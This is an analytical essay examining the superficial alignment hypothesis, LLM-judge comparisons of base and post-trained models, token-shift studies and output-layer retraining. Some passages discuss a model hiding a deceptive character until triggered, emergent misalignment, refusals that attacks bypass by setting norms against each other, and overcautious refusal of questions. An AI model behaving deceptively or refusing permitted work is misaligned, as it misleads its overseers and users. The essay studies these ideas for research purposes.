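# What "superficial" means in the superficial alignment hypothesis, and how LLM judges inflate the evidence for it

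## The superficial alignment hypothesis and how chat models are compared

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a large language model to predict text, such as web pages, papers and code, in a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to act as an assistant. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the model picks up nearly all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and the later stage mostly teaches it a way of presenting answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA*, where they turned a pretrained model into a competitive assistant with only 1,000 training examples.

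Much of the support for the hypothesis comes from comparing a model that went through little or none of the second stage with one that went through all of it. Both models answer the same questions, another language model scores the answers, and the scores come out close. How strongly this result supports the hypothesis depends on how the models differ, what the scores measure and what exactly the hypothesis claims.

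### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the text is a question, an answer is only one plausible continuation.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced an early assistant model, has a good example. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it produced more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since a page that contains one such request could well be a list of them.

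*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways a base model responds to a question. The model may repeat the question, make up more questions or add background to the one it received. It may also answer, but incoherently or unhelpfully. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows one such answer. Asked for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B listed an increase in the money supply three times in slightly different words. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B further trained on conversations, wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs.

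Yet Zheng and colleagues also observed that base models and the assistants built on them scored nearly the same on standard tests of knowledge, such as the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, even though people strongly preferred the assistants. This gap makes the hypothesis attractive because the two models seem to contain much the same knowledge, but the assistant is far better at conveying it.

What a base model "learned in pretraining" can come from more than raw web text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Before calling the base model finished, the team trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected material, deliberately including instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare it for later training. A base model trained this way has already seen many questions followed by answers.

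### What the later training changes

Post-training is everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on prompts paired with the responses they want. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the model as still learning by predicting the next token, so the difference from pretraining is the data. Developers wrap each message in a chat template, a set of markers for who is speaking, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that all the post-training stages rely on it. With enough examples, the model learns to answer after the marker for the assistant's turn and where to stop. But SFT isn't limited to teaching layout, because the model also trains on the facts and reasoning in the responses.

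In preference optimisation, the assistant writes two responses to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts what raters will prefer. They then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its responses higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Unlike SFT, which gives the assistant only responses to imitate, preference optimisation also gives it examples of what to avoid.

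Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. A fixed rule replaces the reward model. The stages and their order also vary between models. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a last alignment stage, while one branch of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. A finding about one developer's post-training may therefore not apply to another's.

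The amount of post-training has also grown. In 2022 OpenAI said its post-training used under 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) count about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues spent roughly 47 days pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version and 9 days post-training it, and later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days. Days overstate post-training's share of the computation, because many of its runs used fewer processors. *LIMA*'s results drew attention because it used only 1,000 examples, a tiny number by comparison.

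In-context alignment goes further and doesn't change the model's weights. The researcher writes a prompt with a description of a helpful assistant, a few sample questions and answers, and finally the user's question. A base model continuing this text tends to answer in the same style. Lin and colleagues used three samples, which together with the description came to 1,011 tokens. They wrote the answers in the style of a commercial chatbot, restating the question warmly, using numbered points where suitable, and ending with a short summary. In one sample, the user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines and offers constructive advice. Without the prompt, the model continues text as before.

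From here on, a *lightly tuned model* is a base model adapted with at most about a thousand examples, a small set of new parameters, or a prompt alone. A *fully post-trained model* has gone through its developer's whole post-training process.

### The hypothesis and its corollary

*LIMA* defines the hypothesis as the claim that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Pretraining text comes in many formats, such as forum threads, exam papers, news reports and lists of prompts, and a base model can produce any of them. On this view, post-training narrows the model's output to the formats in which a helpful assistant replies to a user.

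"Alignment" here means training a model to act as an assistant. In AI safety, the word has a wider meaning, which concerns whether a system's aims match human ones. Because of this difference, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, prefer to say that developers "adapt" a model.

The idea behind the superficial alignment hypothesis predates the name. In 2022, OpenAI suggested that its further training of GPT-3 "unlocks" capabilities that the model already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It reasoned that this training was too small a share of the total to teach the model much that was new.

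Zhou and colleagues draw a corollary from the hypothesis that if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. People often conflate this corollary with the hypothesis, but it is a separate claim, because the number of examples needed doesn't show whether the model learned a format or a capability. A few hundred examples might teach a base model the rule of a simple cipher it had never met, which would be a new capability learned from a small dataset. A very intricate answer format, on the other hand, might take a hundred thousand examples to learn, even though only the format of the answers would change. Success with 1,000 examples is some evidence for the hypothesis, which predicts it, but it does not establish that those examples taught only format, let alone that the millions of examples in another developer's post-training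 did.

The wording of the hypothesis has also changed. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) paraphrases it as the claim that alignment mainly alters output style "rather than core capabilities", which drops the original's explicit claim about knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that "knowledge", "capabilities" and the phrase about formats never had precise definitions. I think they are right that this explains part of the dispute, because two researchers can accept the same results and still disagree about whether those results refute the hypothesis.

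### How a language model judges answers

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so a person or a model has to judge the responses. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to do this, and it works in one of two ways.

An LLM judge can score a single answer on a scale. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and to return only a whole number from 0 to 100. Lin and colleagues had their judges rate six qualities separately from 1 to 5 and give reasons. A judge can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, often with the option of calling a tie.

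Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between scoring each answer separately and choosing the better of two. Separate scores can miss subtle differences between answers and are likely to shift if the judge changes. Direct choices are steadier, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

Testers usually avoid that growth by comparing every model with one fixed baseline. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's. Take three prompts and two models:

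| Prompt | Lightly tuned model against the baseline | Fully post-trained model against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a quick dinner | Win | Win |
| Describe the causes of the Great Depression | Win | Loss |
| Solve a problem in algebra | Loss | Win |
| **Win rate** | **2 of 3, or 67%** | **2 of 3, or 67%** |

The two models have identical win rates, although they did equally well on only one prompt and only one of them could do the algebra. The judge never compared them with each other.

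A tie normally counts as half a win. Some judges give a probability that the model wins instead of a verdict, and the win rate is then the average probability across the prompts. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a baseline compared with itself scores 50% either way. A model with a 50% win rate is therefore on par with the baseline on those prompts, according to that judge.

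Human raters used to do this work, and LLM judges replaced them largely because they are cheaper and faster. For AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of this kind, 1,000 human judgements cost $300 and took an estimated ten hours or so. Its GPT-4 judge made the same number for $13.60 in about 24 minutes, so a team can afford to test a new version of its model every day.

There was some evidence to support replacing human raters with LLM judges. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Zhou and colleagues used crowd workers for their main comparison, then repeated it with GPT-4 and saw largely the same trends. These checks show that a judge can reproduce people's preferences between answers, but not that the preferred answers are correct.

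### From a near-tie to a conclusion

The argument from judged comparisons to the hypothesis runs as follows:

1. A lightly tuned model scores about as well as a fully post-trained one.
2. So the rest of post-training added little.
3. So what post-training adds is superficial.

Lin and colleagues found that the base model Llama-2-70b, given their prompt, averaged 4.74 out of 5, while Meta's RLHF version of the same model averaged 4.67. They took this as further support for the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues reasoned similarly when they wrote that competing with the best models after so little tuning "strongly supports" it.

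Each step can fail, and the following sections test them. The scores may be close because the judge rewards length or layout that both models share, or because the fully post-trained model was weak. Even if the scores are sound, the prompts may not have tested what post-training added. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. A small addition also isn't necessarily superficial. For example, a model that learned only to admit when it does not know something would write most of its answers exactly as before, but its users would have gained more than a change of format.

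## Stating the claim: style, knowledge, capability or disposition

The superficial alignment hypothesis combines several claims, and no single test can check them all, so a tester first has to say which one they are testing. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) divides it into claims about knowledge, capabilities and the number of examples a model needs. The claim about examples is the corollary in *LIMA*. None of the three covers what a model tends to do, such as refusing a dangerous request or admitting ignorance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls such tendencies propensities and contrasts them with capabilities, which are what a system can do. Here, "disposition" means the same as "propensity".

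With dispositions added and the corollary set aside, there are four claims to test:

| Claim | Definition | Prediction | Refuting observation | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only style changes** | Post-training alters the format, tone, structure and length of answers and nothing else | Once the styles match, the base model's answers are as correct and as cautious as the fully post-trained model's | A difference in content or conduct that remains after the styles match | Comparing answers rewritten in one style |
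| **No new knowledge** | The model can state no fact that the base model couldn't state under some prompt | A well-prompted base model recalls the same facts | A fact that only the post-trained model can state, whatever the prompt | Questions with known answers, ideally about events after pretraining |
| **No new capability** | The model can do no task that the base model couldn't do | With a good prompt and a fixed number of attempts, the base model solves the same problems | Problems that only the post-trained model solves in that many attempts | Tasks that a program can check, with many attempts at each |
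| **Dispositions stay the same, or change only on the surface** | The model tends to act as before, or a new tendency holds only in ordinary use | Rates of refusing or admitting ignorance stay the same, or return to the old level under pressure | A changed rate that persists in unfamiliar and hostile situations | Many scenarios in which the tendency matters, including attempts to break it |

The disposition claim has a strong and a weak form. Few people would defend the strong form, in which dispositions do not change at all. Millière (2025) observes in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that base models have no particular disposition to refuse risky requests, whereas ChatGPT politely declines to explain how to make a bomb. The serious dispute is over whether such changes are more than superficial.

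The style claim implies the other three if "only" is taken literally. But the claims about knowledge, capability and dispositions are independent of one another. A developer could train a model to say "I don't know" where it used to guess, which would change a disposition without adding a fact. Training on last month's news could add facts without changing the model's reasoning or refusals. Training on algebra could add a reasoning skill without changing the tone of the model's answers.

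In practice, these changes can also happen at different rates. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on math and multi-step questions, then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. The model had largely stopped making formatting errors after 100 examples, so someone who checked only format would have thought training was complete, but its reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew into the thousands.

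The evidence that capability and disposition are distinct is thinner. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured how well models identify the task a user wants done. On each of two sets of tasks, 39% of the variation between models in this was unrelated to their ability to do the tasks. The result was statistically clear on one set and borderline on the other, and working out what a user wants is arguably a capability too.

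Dispositions also need different scoring, because more capability generally means more success, while a tendency can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) therefore multiplies a curve that rises with the tendency by one that falls, so that success is most likely in a band between the extremes. In one example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). An overcautious model and a reckless one would both choose badly. The paper uses easy test questions so that a bad choice reflects a tendency and not a lack of ability. A test of whether models admit ignorance needs a similar design, since a model that declines every question never gets a fact wrong.

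### One question, four answers

Suppose a healthy adult asks: "I have 500 mg paracetamol tablets, and I took a cold remedy this morning. How many tablets can I take today?" The usual limit is 4 grams in 24 hours, or eight tablets. But many cold remedies contain paracetamol, which counts towards the limit, and the user hasn't named the product. Here are four possible answers, each with three bullet points in the same friendly tone:

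| Answer | Daily limit | 500 mg tablets in total | The cold remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 g | 8 | "It may contain paracetamol. I can't tell how much, so check the label first." |
| One wrong fact | 5 g | 10 | Same as above |
| One wrong inference | 4 g | 10 | Same as above |
| No uncertainty admitted | 4 g | 8 | "It makes no difference, so you can take all eight." |

A judge that scored layout and tone would rate all four answers equally, although three could harm the user. A test that checked only the number of tablets would do better, but it would pass the answer that admits no uncertainty. It also couldn't distinguish the wrong fact from the wrong inference, since both lead to ten tablets.

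To tell the causes apart, the tester has to ask more questions. Asking for the daily limit in several wordings tests whether the model knows it. Giving the model the 4-gram limit and asking how many tablets that makes tests whether it can make the inference. For the last answer, the tester can ask separately whether cold remedies ever contain paracetamol. If the model replies that many do, it had the relevant knowledge and gave a confident answer anyway. One such answer could be a fluke, so the tester needs to ask many questions that leave out a necessary detail before making a claim about the model's disposition.

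Suppose the sound answer is typical of a fully post-trained model, and the overconfident one is typical of a lightly tuned version of the same base model. That would count against the style claim and the strong form of the disposition claim, but it would leave open whether post-training had added any knowledge or capability.

### What counts as format, knowledge or capability

The word "format" can be stretched to cover more than style. Many of the training answers written for *LIMA* begin by acknowledging the question. *LIMA* reports that this consistent format generally improved the model's performance, and suggests that it helps the model form a chain of thought, much as an instruction to think step by step does. If so, a change of format can change which problems a model solves. The training data also included 13 toxic or malicious requests, with answers that declined some or all of the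 request and explained why. Declining a request is not a matter of format, although the polite wording is. If "format" covered written-out reasoning and refusals as well as layout, hardly anything that post-training does could refute the hypothesis. A safer rule is to count as style only what an editor could change without altering the answer's claims, its reasoning or how far it complies with the request.

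"Knowledge" means facts that a model can state correctly under some prompt that doesn't supply them. A model can score better on factual questions without gaining new knowledge. Raghavendra's team wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. The base model got 8% of the direct questions right. After training on multi-step questions that contained no information about those events, it got 32%. The training can't have supplied the missing facts, so it must have made the model better at recalling or guessing answers it was already able to produce.

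"Capability" is the hardest of these terms to apply, because it's unclear whether a model has a skill that appears only under one rare prompt. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance across many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. A skill that depends on one peculiar prompt fails that standard. But the same paper calls a skill latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent only if the model needs training to acquire it. So a critic of the hypothesis can be right that the base model lacks the skill for practical purposes, and a defender can also be right that post-training didn't create it.

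The other hard case is a skill that appears only once in many samples. A language model can in principle produce nearly any answer, but so can a program that picks tokens at random. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask which behaviours a model can produce within a practical budget of attempts, search and training. They call these behaviours the model's accessible support. Post-training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and as creation if it adds new ones.

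Whether a model counts as having a capability can depend on how many attempts it is allowed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a problem as beyond a model if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt is below about 0.023, roughly the highest chance that 128 straight failures would leave plausible, and as within its capability if the chance is at least 0.125, or one expected success in eight attempts. A model that gets each of a problem's five independent steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate on each step to 70%, that probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. By this standard the model has gained a capability, though it has learned no new facts and could already do each step some of the time.

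Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training models on single operations in four algebraic systems, then giving them problems that chained two to five operations. The product of a model's success rates on the individual steps predicted its success on whole problems, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

But a model with success probability *p* solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For the five-step problem before training, that probability is 27% for 128 attempts and 91% for 1,000. If 1,000 attempts were allowed, Li and Liu's definition would put the solution within the base model's reach, and the same training would count as elicitation. The tester should therefore set the number of attempts in advance and match it to how the model will be used. Someone asking about paracetamol reads one answer, whereas a programmer with automatic tests can discard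 hundreds of failed attempts.

### The elicitation reading

Nathan Lambert's *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in Interconnects, presents the elicitation reading, in which post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours already in the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then find much of their speed from aerodynamic work during the season. His team raised OLMoE Instruct's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining.

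Lambert treats the superficial alignment hypothesis as another name for this theory, but he thinks the hypothesis is wrong as stated. He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He calls the effect of other training data "far from 'superficial.'" For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write long chains of reasoning and do better on a range of reasoning tests.

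So Lambert rejects the style claim while largely accepting that post-training adds no capability. These positions are consistent if the base model could already reason this way occasionally and post-training made it do so routinely. Post-training would then have changed what the model tends to do, even though the change appears as a higher mathematics score. Li and Liu likewise write that better performance is evidence of changed tendencies but does not by itself prove that the model can reach anything new.

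Changing only a model's tendencies can produce large gains. Many reinforcement-learning methods penalise the model for moving away from the base model. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(*R*/β), where *R* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the base model gives a common wrong answer 1,000 times as often as the right one. The right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A benchmark score can jump at that point, although the base model could already give both answers. No reward could raise the right answer's probability if it started at zero.

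The main counterargument is that post-training teaches specific skills. Lambert cites OpenMathInstruct-2, where performance improved with training on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples. He answers that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can now do far better. This is a reasonable case for elicitation in mathematics. But he also concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and says it is often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. That assumption would explain away almost any counterexample, so it can't be used as evidence.

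Lambert also counts late training on selected, high-quality data as post-training, while the Olmo 3 team includes it in training the base model. A skill learned during that training would count against the capability claim under Lambert's definition, but for it under the Olmo 3 team's.

Some people extend the elicitation reading to dispositions. The forum post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* describes a theory in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, as the default. If this theory is right, post-training can greatly change how a model usually behaves without creating the Assistant character.

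### Did the hypothesis ever promise safety?

*MetaAI*, an early LessWrong post attacking *LIMA*, already included the idea that a model contains many characters. The post complained that *LIMA* ran no standard benchmarks and reported ties together with wins. *LIMA*'s headline figure was that people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. With the ties removed, the post estimated that people would prefer *LIMA*'s answer in only 29%.

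The post's more important objection, about dispositions, was that RLHF is meant to make harmful, false and deceptive output rarer, and that preferences over ordinary prompts are a poor test of this. A chatbot that gives slightly better answers but abuses its user 10% of the time is the worse chatbot, even if it wins most comparisons. Zhou and colleagues did test *LIMA* on 30 sensitive prompts, and it responded safely to 80% of them, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. But they had written most of the test prompts themselves, and they didn't try the sensitive ones on the other models, so there was nothing to compare the 80% with.

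Under the heading *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, the author went further and argued that simple fine-tuning or prompting can't ensure safe responses. Pretraining text includes the words of harmful people, so a base model can imitate them. A small set of good examples can't rule out a deceptive character that would give exactly those answers until something triggered it to behave differently.

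One commenter replied that the hypothesis isn't about "ensuring" anything, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The author answered that, under the corollary, a small set of examples can tune a model "sufficiently", and that if the corollary is false, so is the hypothesis. The author conceded that Zhou and colleagues never defined "sufficiently", and that safe responses 80% of the time might meet their standard.

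The commenter was right about the wording, since *LIMA*'s definition doesn't cover how reliably a tuned model behaves. The author's reply doesn't fix the argument, because the corollary could be false even if the hypothesis were true. The argument about hidden characters is also too broad, since a deceptive character could fit any finite set of examples, however large. The author thought RLHF could avoid the problem in theory, because a model trained with it is no longer purely a text predictor, but offered little evidence beyond GPT-4 and Claude having turned out better than expected.

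One commenter in the thread noted that benchmarks such as MMLU, which the post had wanted, measure capabilities that this kind of training rarely improves. Those benchmarks would have tested other claims and left the complaint about safety unanswered. Another commenter said that a model whose responses are good 99.7% of the time is very different from one with a 99.7% chance of always being safe, whatever anyone asks it. A tester can estimate the rate of good responses from a sample of prompts, but even a perfect score on ordinary prompts doesn't show how the model will respond to someone trying to break it.

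### Three meanings of "superficial"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial". It can mean that a change affects only appearance, which is the style claim. Lin and colleagues found that most differences between base and tuned models fall on stylistic tokens, which is evidence for this claim. But a count of tokens gives little weight to rare differences that matter. In the paracetamol example, changing "4 g" to "5 g" alters a single digit and makes the answer dangerous.

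"Superficial" can also mean that a change takes little to produce. Vergara-Browne and colleagues sort much of the support for the hypothesis into three arguments: that a model needs only a few examples, a few changed parameters or a good prompt to perform well. They put all three on one scale, task complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. Raghavendra's models kept improving with thousands of examples, but that doesn't contradict this version of the hypothesis, because a model may reach a high score with little adaptation and still have room to improve.

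The small amount of training needed for alignment bears mainly on the claims about knowledge and capability. A thousand examples can contain only a limited number of new facts, so if a model trained on them can suddenly answer questions on every subject, it probably learned most of the answers earlier. The small amount of training is much weaker evidence about dispositions, because a small intervention can greatly change how a model behaves. A one-line instruction to refuse every request would do so, and in emergent misalignment a small amount of narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

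Finally, "superficial" can mean easily undone, which bears on the weak form of the disposition claim. Millière accepts that post-training makes models much less likely to misbehave in regular use. But he argues that it only reinforces "shallow behavioral dispositions", because models lack a robust ability to notice and resolve conflicts between the norms they are trained on. An attacker can exploit this by making the norms of being helpful and avoiding harm conflict.

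How easily a change can be undone doesn't show how much training it took or whether it affected only style. A developer may spend months training a model to refuse dangerous requests, only for one clever prompt to bypass the refusals. A model may also keep using bullet points however often its user asks it to stop, even though that habit is purely stylistic. A successful attack on a model's refusals is therefore evidence that the new disposition is fragile, but not that post-training changed only style.

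## Measuring how small the change is

Some evidence for the hypothesis doesn't depend on a judge preferring one answer to another. Researchers have counted the tokens that post-training changes, retrained only a model's last layer, and searched for the shortest program that makes a base model score well. A change can be small on one of these measures and large on another.

### Counting changed tokens

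Lin and colleagues compared base and tuned models token by token:

1. Give the tuned model a question and let it write a whole answer, always taking its most probable token.
2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the question and everything the tuned model has written so far.
3. Rank the base model's candidates for the next token by probability, and find the place of the token that the tuned model chose.
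4. Call the position unshifted if the token comes first, marginal if it comes second or third, and shifted if it comes lower.

Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its RLHF version and with Vicuna-7B, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the first pair, tested on 1,000 questions, the base model ranked 77.7% of the RLHF version's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The remaining 7.8%, outside the top three, count as shifted. They put the shifted share across the three pairs at 5 to 7%, but their conclusion gives 5 to 8%, which fits the 7.8% better.

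The two models also agree more as an answer goes on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice is on average among the base model's top five tokens, and towards the end the base model gives that choice a probability close to 1.

This is good evidence that the base model already has much of the knowledge. In one example the answer was "Chihuahua", and the breed's name, weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions. The base model could write the answer after seeing only "Thank you for asking! The", which contains no hint of it.

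But most tokens in an answer are a much easier test than that. The base model continues the tuned model's text, not its own. Once "Jerry" appears in that text as the creator of Superman, "Siegel" is easy to predict. Any fluent text is full of such tokens, so we should expect a high rate of agreement. A useful control would be to have the base model rank the tokens in answers from an unrelated and much stronger model. If it also ranked most of those tokens first, the 77.7% would be little evidence about post-training.

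The growing agreement is ambiguous for the same reason. It may mean that post-training matters mainly for how an answer opens, as Lin and colleagues conclude. But a longer prefix also gives the base model more information about the subject, format and tone, which would improve its predictions whether or not that conclusion is right.

The comparison also doesn't show what the base model would have written alone. The base model would have picked a different token at more than one position in five. Llama-2-7B-chat's answers averaged 247 words, so that is at least 55 different choices per answer, about 19 of them at shifted positions. After the first different choice, the base model would be writing a different text, which the method doesn't examine.

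Ranks also don't show how much a difference matters. In the Superman answer, after "two American comic book", the base model favoured "writers" (58%) over "artists" (13%), while the tuned model was almost evenly split between them and chose "artists". That position counts as marginal, though the change is trivial. Some of the difference may come from the prompt rather than training, since only the tuned model's prompt included a long system message.

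Other single tokens reverse an answer. Suppose a user asks about cleaning a drain with bleach and ammonia, and the tuned model replies, "You cannot mix them, because they react to form a toxic gas." The base model might have put "can" instead of "cannot". But given the words "You cannot mix them, because", it could well finish the sentence the same way, so every later position would be unshifted. The count would then be one changed token, even though that token changed the advice from dangerous to safe.

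"Cannot" is among the most frequently shifted tokens, along with "However", "Here" and "To". Lin and colleagues group words of refusal and safety warnings with greetings and transitions as "stylistic", but a refusal is a matter of disposition rather than style.

### How much a few tokens can do

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much changed tokens matter by swapping them. They studied models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. At each position, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' predictions. This divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap. For two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, it was near zero at more than 98% of positions for the model trained with SimpleRL and more than 83% for the one trained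 with DAPO.

They then let the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but had the trained model choose the token wherever the two diverged strongly. They also did the reverse, putting the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions:

| Trained model | Model writing the solution | Tokens replaced per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
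|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5%) | 26% | About 8% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | About 8% |

Changing 4 to 10% of the tokens was enough to produce or erase the whole gain from training. Lin and colleagues took about the same share of shifted tokens as a sign of superficiality. Most of the replacements were plausible, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals, but they led the model into a different line of reasoning.

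Where the models diverged strongly, the trained model's most likely token was already in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Lin and colleagues' method sorts positions by that token's rank in the base model, so it would count most of these positions as unshifted or marginal.

The same result supports the elicitation reading of post-training. Under DAPO, only about 5% of the trained model's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, and under SimpleRL almost none did. Training mostly selected among continuations that were already plausible under the base model. Meng and colleagues caution that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter, since DAPO, the stronger method, made more of them. The base model also didn't find the better path by itself, because the trained model chose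 the token at every fork.

The share of changed tokens also varies with the training method. Meng and colleagues found that SFT changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did on the same base model. A low share may therefore reflect the training method as much as the depth of what the model learned. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning might be less superficial than earlier findings suggested.

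### Retraining only the output layer

Another approach is to limit where a model can change and measure how much of post-training's effect the limited change reproduces. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling its tokens, without changing how it relates them to one another.

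Chen and colleagues turned this into an experiment. A language model's layers convert the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. A final matrix *W*, the output layer, converts *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They froze everything in the base model except *W*, and trained a correction to *W* so that the base model's next-token probabilities came as close as possible to the fully post-trained model's. Because the target was the post-trained model's predictions, they avoided teaching the base model anything from an outside source.

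They compared the result with the base model, with the in-context alignment prompt from Lin and colleagues, and with fine-tuning on *LIMA*'s examples. These are the figures for Llama-2-7B:

| Model | GSM8K, correct | TruthfulQA, true and informative | AdvBench, most harmful rating | ToxiGen, toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% | 0.77 |
| Base with prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 7% | 0.00 |
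| Base with *LIMA*'s examples | 5.8% | 42% | 84% | 0.86 |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Fully post-trained | 23.0% | 68% | 0% | 0.00 |

GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common falsehoods. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and ToxiGen tests for toxic language.

The new output layer reproduced all of the post-trained model's gains on safety and toxicity. On GSM8K it recovered about half of the gain for this model and 58% across the 7B and 13B versions. On TruthfulQA it recovered 78% across the two versions, with nearly all of the shortfall in the 13B model. In two other models, it recovered less of the gain on GSM8K, about a quarter for Mistral-7B and about two-fifths for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It recovered about three-quarters of the gain on TruthfulQA for each.

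The lightly tuned models did much worse than the fully post-trained model. The prompt and *LIMA*'s examples each recovered about a tenth or less of the 7B model's gain on GSM8K. Fine-tuning on *LIMA*'s examples even raised the share of the most harmful answers from 66% to 84%. Yet models like these support the hypothesis when a judge compares general answers.

On one GSM8K problem, a retrained output layer gave the base model a better layout, and with it most of the solution, but not the correct sum. A customer buys three kinds of pastry, at total prices of $204, $160 and $330. The base model added three unit prices and got $203. With the new output layer, it worked through the purchase in order and multiplied correctly, but added the totals to get $894. The post-trained model gave the right answer, $694. Even when the base model was given the post-trained model's working up to the first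 digit of that answer, it gave 8 a higher probability than 6.

The base and post-trained models differ most in the first ten or so tokens, and the new output layer removed nearly all of that difference. The later differences were smaller to begin with but harder to remove, so a small divergence late in an answer isn't necessarily shallow.

Only the GSM8K scores don't depend on a model's judgement, because a program checks the last number in each answer. A GPT model rated the AdvBench answers for harm, two fine-tuned Llama models judged the TruthfulQA answers, and a classifier scored toxicity. A plain refusal is easy to recognise, so style bias probably matters little on AdvBench. It could matter more on TruthfulQA, where the judges had to assess truth and informativeness. Each of these two tests also had only 100 questions, too few to distinguish 66% from 68%.

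Chen and colleagues trained the output layer on 421 AdvBench questions and tested it on others from the same set, so their safety result covers only requests similar to those in training. For such requests, the base model's hidden state must already have separated harmful from harmless, since the new layer could only map that hidden state to words. The result does show how little it takes to make a base model refuse. But calling the change "restyling" again treats a disposition, in this case the tendency to refuse harmful requests, as style.

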